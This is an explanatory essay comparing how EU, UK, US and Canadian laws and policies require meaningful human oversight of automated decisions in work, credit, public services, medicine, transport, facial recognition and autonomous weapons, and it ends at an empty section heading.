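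The Act exempts some systems with a minor role, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. However, a listed system never qualifies if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or performance at work. A credit model profiles loan applicants, but a program that only sorts their applications by the branch that received them probably doesn't.

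As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use an old hiring tool for years without appointing a supervisor under the Act, and would have a reason to delay improvements that count as significant changes.

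Once the duties apply, deployers will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and cooperate with the authorities. Six months is short for checking a supervisor's work, because a rejected applicant may learn only a year later that the employer hired nobody over fifty, and by then the record of what the recruiter saw may be gone. Banks keep their logs under the rules for financial records, and following their sector's rules on internal governance also counts as monitoring the system, but they must still appoint competent supervisors.

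### The UK's choice between review and rights

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

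British organisations no longer need a special justification to automate most serious decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) reports. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, which an organisation can use in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or with a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

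Article 22C sets no requirements for the competence or authority of the human who intervenes, though it would be odd if Parliament had meant an untrained clerk. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify kinds of case that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out approvals that take a few seconds, but they could also accept a weak form of review, which would remove the safeguards from everyone it covered.

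For now, most of the detail comes from the ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which appeared as a draft on 31 March and was still a draft in June. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The draft guidance is therefore a good indication of the regulator's view, but it is not settled law.

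The test in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the model doesn't count, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies for the job. By the same test, a bank can't claim meaningful human involvement in a simple loan formula just because lending experts chose every weight in it, since none of them considered the particular customer.

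The ICO's draft *What is ADM?* (2026) also says that organisations must consider the three parts of the rule together: whether the system makes a decision, whether that decision is significant and whether a human was meaningfully involved. Suppose a hospital system sorts arriving patients by urgency and a doctor later treats each of them carefully. If the hospital identifies treatment as the decision, a human made it. But for a patient whom the system left waiting six hours, the sorting was the significant decision, and nobody reviewed it.

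### Work

The rules on work have led to the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about individuals, the Uber fine mentioned earlier. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined Uber 824,990,000 euros.

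The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips drivers didn't intend to complete. Suspensions for fraud were temporary, but the Dutch authority said the software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and considered the loss of income significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

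Uber disputes both the findings and the amount. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions and other years. The authority based the fine on turnover, not the number of drivers, and PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, below the 4% maximum. The European Data Protection Board reported that, as of 8 October, no court had given a final ruling on Uber's appeal.

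If the authority has its facts right, this was an easy case because nobody looked at the decisions, so it doesn't show how much review would have been enough. The appeal could still clarify whether a later review can make up for an automatic suspension. A review a week later may restore a driver's account but not the week's income. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. That seems right for low ratings, which build up over months and leave time for a review. It is less obvious for ongoing fraud, where a company might reasonably block an account at once and have a person examine it within hours. Even then, Article 22 would require the company to show that an exception applied.

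The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies such as Uber, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

The directive also requires supervisors to have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating them for doing so. The AI Act has no equivalent protection, although the example of the Polish employment advisers described earlier shows why one is useful. A supervisor may still find it hard to prove that a bad appraisal was punishment for overriding too often, but if the platform had set a target for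 agreeing with the system, that target would be evidence against it.

Hiring is harder to regulate because employers usually have someone formally approve the decision. In its recruitment report, the ICO found that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that many were making solely automated ones. In one of its examples, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but reviews green candidates carefully and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

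On this view, the law applies to each decision, not to the process as a whole. If 1,000 people apply and the tool rates 600 of them red, the employer may have made 600 solely automated decisions and 400 human ones, even with the same manager using the same tool. The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or let the tool decide and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Some employers seem to have chosen automation without considering the safeguards. The ICO cites a survey by a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

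The choice helps candidates less than it appears to. Reading the 600 red applications at three minutes each would take 30 hours, whereas providing a contact address for complaints takes very little work. Employers will often prefer the safeguards, and most rejected candidates won't use them. That may still be better than the present pretence of review, because candidates will at least know that a tool rejected them. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated hiring decisions for its joint enforcement action in 2027.

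American lawmakers have tried many wordings. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview from the Social Science Research Council, finds bills that prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, make a human the "final" decision-maker, or require "oversight", "meaningful review" or "intervention". These requirements differ a lot in practice. An employer can meet the first by also checking that the applicant has a work permit, and the second by having a manager approve two hundred rejections without reading them.

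California's privacy regulations are more precise. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about work, lending, housing, education or health care must tell people about the technology in advance and usually let them opt out or appeal to a qualified human reviewer. These duties do not apply if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

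In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. A 2026 bill, SB 947, revived the idea and would require a person to check the system's conclusion independently. An independent check is more useful than a final signature because it gives the reviewer a reason to investigate. A warehouse manager who has to find out why a worker clocked in late, rather than just approve a warning, may discover that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

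Colorado has gone furthest in addressing employers' claims that a human decided. SB 26-189, the state's 2026 law on automated decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets people ask for human review after an adverse decision. Under its November 2026 rules, if the person who made a decision had reviewed a score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision.

The presumption removes an advantage that employers get elsewhere from involving a human. Suppose a hiring manager sees that an applicant scored 35%, reads the whole CV and rejects the applicant. In the UK, this careful reading would probably take the decision outside Articles 22A to 22D, but in Colorado the law likely applies because the manager saw the score. Colorado's approach is fairer to the applicant, who can't know whether the score influenced the manager. It also fits the experiments described earlier, in which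 advice changed people's choices even when they often disagreed with it. To show that the score made no difference, an employer could have its managers record a decision before they see the score.

### Credit

Someone refused a loan in the EU can rely on several laws at once. Article 22 of the GDPR applies if nobody at the bank really decides, and the SCHUFA judgment extends it to a credit agency whose score the bank follows. Under the consumer credit directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, the customer has a right to human intervention even if a loan officer read the file before refusing. The AI Act will eventually require a trained supervisor as well, but that person's job is to reduce the system's risks, not to answer the customer.

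In the United States, a lender may let a computer refuse a loan without any human involvement. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses the loan, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

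The lender in the loan example could tick "length of employment", which appears on the regulation's sample form. The reason must be something the lender actually considered, but under the official commentary the lender need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The customer would learn that length of employment mattered, but not that six years at a previous employer would have been enough for a loan. The lender also has no duty to listen if the customer points this out.

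A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps when a credit report contains an error. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and the customer can dispute an entry, which the agency must then generally investigate within 30 days. The law doesn't require anyone to reconsider the loan after a correction, and it doesn't help the customer who changed jobs, because the starting date in the file is accurate.

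The American approach has advantages. Every refused applicant is entitled to reasons, even if a human made the decision, so a lender gains nothing by pretending that someone reviewed the file. Regulators can also check compliance more easily than they can check how carefully an officer read a file. They can rerun the model to see whether the stated reasons were the ones that mattered, and lenders generally have to keep the records of consumer applications for 25 months after the decision. The weakness is that the law doesn't require anyone to judge whether an accurately stated reason is a good one, so a lender could dismiss all its loan officers and still comply as long as its notices were accurate.

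### Public services

Public authorities have less freedom than banks because courts can review how they reach decisions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review determines whether a British council's decision is solely automated, and that councils must also provide human review to people affected by automated decisions.

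*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that the safeguards in Article 22C stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI system strongly influenced the outcome. Suppose a council stops two people's housing support because of the same fraud score. The system decides the first case alone, while in the second an official reads the score and signs the decision. Only the first person has a right under Article 22C to information about the decision and to contest it, although the score may have been equally wrong about both.

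Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill the gap. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, the House of Lords held that a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. An official who signs off a fraud score without finding out what it measures, or whether it fits the household being assessed, may not have taken those steps. The decision could then be unlawful even though a human made it.

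This argument is promising because it depends on what the official did, not on whether an official was present. However, it gives affected people less than Article 22C does. They have to go to court, usually within three months, and show that the inquiry was inadequate, which is hard for someone who doesn't know there was a score. Judges also let the authority decide how much to investigate unless its choice was unreasonable. The duty doesn't bind private companies such as banks, so it can't help the customers of a lender whose officer merely signs off on decisions.

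Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger protection. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), concludes that people often don't know that AI affects decisions about them. The committee also says that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on that view.

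The committee also objects that large technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find faults. It calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposals would also require organisations to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people and explain what they use it for. For someone who wants to bring a Tameside challenge, disclosure would probably help more than a better definition of review. The law won't change unless the government acts on these recommendations.

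British police and intelligence services follow different versions of the rules. Police forces have safeguards much like those in Article 22C, but may withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must have the decision reconsidered, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. This is a sensible substitute, because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The rules would therefore not apply if an analyst could have stepped in but never looked at the decision.

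Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers most federal departments, sets out in advance which decisions a human must make. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about it. The score places the system on one of four impact levels, from brief and easily reversed effects (level I) to irreversible ones (level IV). The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department must publish the result, and people affected by the decisions must have a way to challenge them.

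This saves reviewers' time for the decisions that can do the most harm, and it makes the department explain itself before anyone has suffered. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself and can reduce its own score. Level III starts just above 50% of the possible points, and a department that takes enough precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias, has its score reduced by 15%. A system that scored 55% would drop to about 47% and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The precautions may make errors rarer, but they don't make the effects of an error easier to reverse. It would be better to let precautions reduce the department's other duties, but still require a human to make the final decision wherever the possible harm is serious.

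### The rules compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Decisions covered | Who reviews, and when | What the reviewer needs | Who has to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force, reform proposed) | Serious decisions in work, credit and public services | A person who decides beforehand, or one who reconsiders on request where the law allows automation | Authority and competence to change the decision | The organisation |
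| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Uses of high-risk systems | Appointed supervisors during use, not necessarily case by case | Competence, training, authority and support | Provider and deployer, to the authorities |
| Platform Work Directive (national laws due by 2 December 2026) | Restrictions, suspensions and other serious decisions about platform workers | A human who decides, and a review within two weeks on request | Competence, training, authority to override, and protection from dismissal for doing so | The platform |
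| EU consumer credit directive (applies since 20 November 2026) | Consumer loans with automated processing of personal data | A person at the lender, on request | Ability to review the assessment | The lender |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (in force since 5 February 2026) | Serious decisions in work, credit and public services | A person who decides beforehand, or one who intervenes on request | Under the draft guidance, real influence, authority, discretion and competence | The organisation |
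| California privacy regulations (duties from 1 January 2027) | Significant decisions, including work and lending | A person who analyses the output before deciding, or usually an opt-out or appeal | Ability to interpret the output and authority to change the decision | The business |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Important decisions that an automated system influences | A person, on request after an adverse decision | Ability to reconsider the outcome | The organisation, if it denies that a reviewed score had any influence |
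| US credit notices (in force) | Loan refusals and other adverse credit decisions | Nobody | No reviewer required | The lender, which must give accurate and specific reasons |
| Canada's directive (in force) | Federal administrative decisions | A human who makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Authority to make the final decision | The department, in a published assessment |

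## How do the duties differ in medicine, transport, identification and war?

The rules on loans, jobs and benefits mostly assume that a reviewer has time and that the organisation can reverse a mistake. A doctor in an emergency department may have only minutes, and nobody can reverse an air strike. Gaube and colleagues intend their definition of oversight to cover both slow, deliberative decisions and time-critical ones, but lawmakers treat the two differently. When there is time, they tend to name a licensed professional and specify the evidence this person must see. For time-critical decisions, most of the supervision falls to people who test the system beforehand and decide where it may operate, so the person on the spot needs only information they can use at once.

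### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients often counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices and reviews many of them before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

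1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a head scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

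The fourth condition covers both the explanation and who supervises. Software that gives the same advice to patients or their carers still counts as a device, because the exemption relies on a professional's ability to judge the advice.

To meet this condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what information it needs, broadly how it works, which data the developer used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the clinician should also see the relevant facts and any gaps, such as a missing test result. Even if the software is complex or proprietary, the developer should provide enough background in plain language. The most useful information should come first so that the clinician isn't overloaded.

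These recommendations go beyond feature attribution. A doctor who knows that a program relied on a patient's blood pressure still can't tell whether it works for pregnant women. Learning that the developer tested it only on men over 50 would give the doctor a good reason to be careful.

Even a complete explanation doesn't satisfy the FDA if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the rules apply. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly.

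The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is "time critical". A program that warns of kidney failure within three days might or might not qualify.

The first condition is cruder than the fourth. It excludes every program that analyses a scan, however well the program explains its findings, even though a radiologist can often check them by looking at the image. But a doctor may find it hard to check a risk estimate based on thirty ordinary facts in the patient's record.

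Hospitals can still use software that fails the test, but its developer has to comply with the device rules. The exemption therefore lets a clinician's review replace some of the FDA's. This makes sense only if clinicians catch errors, but the agency says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases. The experiments described earlier are a reason to ask for more evidence that they do, such as results from a test with planted errors.

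### Who may refuse to pay for care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and some use software to do so. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's record.

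This person must review and consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. The tool may not base its determination only on data about a group of patients. For example, if it predicts that people with a certain injury need 14 days of nursing care, and an insurer wants to stop paying on day 15, the reviewer has to find out whether this particular patient can walk.

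The reviewer doesn't have to understand the algorithm, which is reasonable because a specialist with the full record can often decide without it. Older provisions also require the insurer to give clinical reasons for a denial and to tell the treating clinician the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, so a surgeon can dispute the decision with that person directly. The ordinary deadline for a decision is five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, so the reviewer usually has time to read the record.

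However, a licensed doctor may still pay little attention to a claim. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. At that speed, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each, so an insurer has a strong financial reason to keep reviews short. California's law sets no minimum time, but it requires doctors to "review and consider" the record, so a regulator can check, for example, whether the doctor opened the file.

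An insurer that reverses a denial on appeal can't always undo the harm caused by the delay. For example, a patient's tumour may grow during a two-month wait for a cancer scan. The professional therefore has to review the case before the denial takes effect.

### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

Pilots usually have less time to decide than insurance doctors, but regulators have much more control over pilots' training. A pilot of a large airliner needs a type rating, a qualification for that particular kind of aircraft. Licensing rules like this can require pilots to know how an aircraft's systems fail and what to do then, which is the kind of specific knowledge the Dutch data protection authority wants from people who review algorithms. This safeguard fails if the manufacturer leaves that information out of the training, as happened with the 737 Max.

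Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into three levels according to how they share work with people, and splits each level in two.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or analyse a situation, for example by marking the runway in a camera image | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose, for example by suggesting airports for a diversion | Full |
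| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks the person directs, in support of the person's goal | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal and can decide and act under their supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, and alerts a person when it needs one | Limited to stepping in after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The supervisor's job changes at 2B. Up to 2A, the system mostly does not act if the pilot does nothing. At 2B the system may act unless the pilot objects, so the pilot has to follow what it is doing and understand its goal. At 3A the pilot may not have been watching, so the alert has to explain the situation without relying on what the pilot already knows.

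EASA also distinguishes explanations by audience. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers while they work. They need understandable, reliable and relevant information, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine accidents.

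Suppose an AI system recommends that a flight divert because of the weather. The pilots need to know that the crosswind at their destination exceeds the aircraft's limit, and how much fuel they would have left at the alternative airport. They can check both facts on their instruments. If the system misread the wind, an investigator will need the raw sensor data, the software version and a record of what the crew saw, so that engineers can replay the recommendation. This information would not have helped the pilots, and could have distracted them during a landing.

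EASA's guidance so far concentrates on levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for them. The AI Act's articles on supervision don't apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles, but the EU must take them into account when it makes rules under its aviation and vehicle laws.

### The driver in the seat and the supervisor elsewhere

Drivers also hold licences, but an ordinary driving test doesn't teach them to supervise a machine. In many cars on sale today, the driver must watch the road constantly, even while the car steers and brakes. More automated cars let the driver look away but may signal them to take over. Gaube and colleagues call this form of supervision "handover", and it requires the person to understand the situation well enough to take control safely.

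If a driver doesn't respond to a request to take control, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which EU countries apply, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before it starts an emergency manoeuvre to stop itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Designers therefore can't rely on the driver to take over in time, so the car must be able to stop safely by itself.

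The driver needs an early, unmistakable warning more than an explanation. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification, and sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge Uber.

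The driver had a duty to watch the road, and an attentive driver might have prevented the death. But Uber had designed a job that required the driver to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened, and had provided no sign when the car's classifications conflicted. An alert at the first conflicting classification could have left about five seconds to brake.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. They must still be fit to take over, and they lose this protection if they don't take over within the time allowed after a request. On journeys without such a person, a licensed company must oversee the vehicle.

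A remote supervisor of driverless cars is in a better position in some ways. They work in an office, don't have to stare at one empty road, and usually step in when a car asks for help. Under German law, a driverless car that can't continue by itself must propose a manoeuvre and send a "technical supervisor" the data needed to judge the situation. The supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre, and can also switch the driving system off. If nobody responds, the car has to put itself into a safe state.

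The remote supervisor should therefore get a view of the road and a specific question, such as whether the car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A list of the inputs that influenced the driving software would mostly waste time. The supervisor still sees only what the cameras show, and can't feel the car slide or hear a police officer shouting.

The number of cars per supervisor matters too, and so does whether supervisors share the work. Suppose one person supervises 40 cars, and each car asks for help at random, about once an hour. If a request takes one minute on average to handle, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes an hour, so about two thirds of requests have to wait. If ten supervisors share 400 cars, each is just as busy, but only about one request in six has to wait because somebody is usually free.

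This calculation assumes that the requests are unrelated. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. According to Waymo, the surge in requests caused delays, and stopped cars added to the congestion. An operator that plans for the average hour will have too few supervisors when a single event makes many cars need help at once. Waiting for confirmation is usually safer than crossing without it, unless the stopped car is blocking an ambulance.

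### Two people who check a face

Identification rarely requires a decision within seconds, so there is usually time for a second opinion. Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The article doesn't cover passport gates that only confirm that travellers are who they claim to be.

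In the text published by the European Commission, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider has to build this requirement into the system or its instructions. The Act's recitals add that one of the two may be the operator, that they may work for different organisations, and that recording both checks in the system's logs can be enough. The rule starts in December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for such systems.

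The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is much easier to justify for an officer at a busy border, who may struggle to find a second checker, than for a detective searching old footage, who can wait until the next day. Police mistakes are also among the most harmful, because they can lead to an arrest. Another article of the Act still prevents police from relying solely on a match from recorded footage to make a decision that legally harms someone, but additional evidence from one person could satisfy that requirement.

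Article 14(5) also requires "separate" checks, but separate checks aren't necessarily independent. Suppose a system produces 200 matches, 40 of them false, and each checker confirms 10% of the false ones.

| How the two checks are related | False matches that both people confirm (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Their mistakes are unrelated | 0.4 |
| Their mistakes all concern the same 8 close lookalikes, and each person confirms half of these | 2 |
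| The second person accepts whatever the first has confirmed | 4 |

One checker alone would confirm 4 false matches, so the second checker in the last row adds nothing. The middle row is probably more realistic for conscientious checkers. Even if they work separately, they compare the same two faces, and some pairs would fool almost anyone. The system makes this worse because it searches for similar faces, so the people it wrongly matches tend to look alike.

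The second check also means that more true matches are wrongly rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of the 160 true matches, one checker loses 8, and two checkers whose mistakes are unrelated lose between 15 and 16. That is acceptable if a match leads to an arrest, but perhaps not if the police are looking for a missing child and only want to ask a passer-by some questions.

An arrest in Detroit shows how a second check can fail. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after facial recognition had matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. Before the arrest, they had asked someone who worked in security for the shop to pick the thief from a set of photos, but that person had seen only the same video. Picking Williams therefore confirmed little more than his resemblance to the man in the video, which was why the software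 had selected him. The police held him for about 30 hours.

An organisation can make the two checks more independent by hiding the first person's answer and the system's score from the second, and by giving the two people different evidence. One could compare the faces while the other finds out where the person was at the time or whether their height fits. The organisation can test how independent the checks are by planting false matches. If each checker confirms 10% of them and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match about 1% of the time. If that happens 5% of the time, their mistakes overlap, and a third person who looks at the same pictures is unlikely to help much.

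### Commanders, operators and autonomous weapons

American policy leaves military leaders a lot of discretion over supervision, even though mistakes in war can be harder to remedy than a false arrest. Someone wrongly arrested can be released and compensated, but an attack on the wrong target may leave nobody to compensate.

The main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive permits both, as long as their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

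Commanders and operators have different duties. The commander decides whether to use the weapon, against what kind of target, in which area and for how long. To do this responsibly, they need to know how the weapon performed in realistic tests and when it fails. The operator activates the weapon, watches it and may be able to stop it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. According to the department's official summary, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the duty to take appropriate care applies to those who authorise or direct the use of these weapons as well as those who operate them.

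The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements". The original 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects the human operators did not intend to target. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander and operator intended. Otherwise, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces first use them.

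The directive exempts some weapons from this senior approval, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against missiles arriving very fast or in large numbers. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 20 kilometres away arrives in just over a minute, so an officer may not have time to approve each shot. In medicine, the FDA does the opposite and subjects time-critical software to more outside review. The difference is defensible as long as the weapon protects people nearby and fires only at missiles. But in 2003 a Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its American crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

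The directive may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, listed January 2023 as the directive's last update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

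Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited it to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". If being in the loop means approving each target, the directive doesn't require it. The same official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. I think that principle is right, but it is fair to hold operators responsible only for what they could have known and prevented.

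### What would count as meaningful human control?

Many governments and campaigners want a stronger standard called meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 popularised in 2013. Supporters of this standard generally want a person to understand the weapon and the circumstances of the attack, have time to think, be able to intervene and answer for the result. The United States has preferred "appropriate human judgment", partly because direct control isn't always an advantage. A guided missile that corrects its own course may kill fewer bystanders than one steered by a frightened soldier.

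In war, the main disagreement is whether human judgement before the launch is enough. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area of 100 square kilometres for enemy tanks for two hours. The commander has studied the area and knows it contains no civilians. After 90 minutes, a convoy of farm vehicles enters, and the drone mistakes one for a tank and attacks it. The commander exercised judgement over the use of force before the launch, but nobody judged whether this particular vehicle should be attacked.

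The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) consider a system to be under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility. This definition doesn't depend on someone watching the drone. The drone fails the first condition because it doesn't respond to the commander's reason for sparing farmers. Having an operator who can only press "approve" doesn't satisfy the definition either. However, the definition is hard to apply before a battle, when nobody knows which reasons will matter.

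Practical limits may work better than a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, place, duration and scale, and require effective human supervision. If the drone could search only 4 square kilometres for ten minutes, the commander's knowledge would be much less likely to be outdated.

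Even a clear rule for weapons would not cover software that only recommends targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, a human was in the loop for every strike, but the software still largely decided whom to attack. CSIS argues that the US should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

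There is no settled vocabulary for autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense, an American news site, China tends to count weapons as autonomous only if they have no human oversight and can't be switched off once in use. It can therefore support a ban that would cover almost no weapons that armies want to build.

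The US Congress may write some of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee approved provisions that emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The same bill urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### What the United States and China agreed in November 2026

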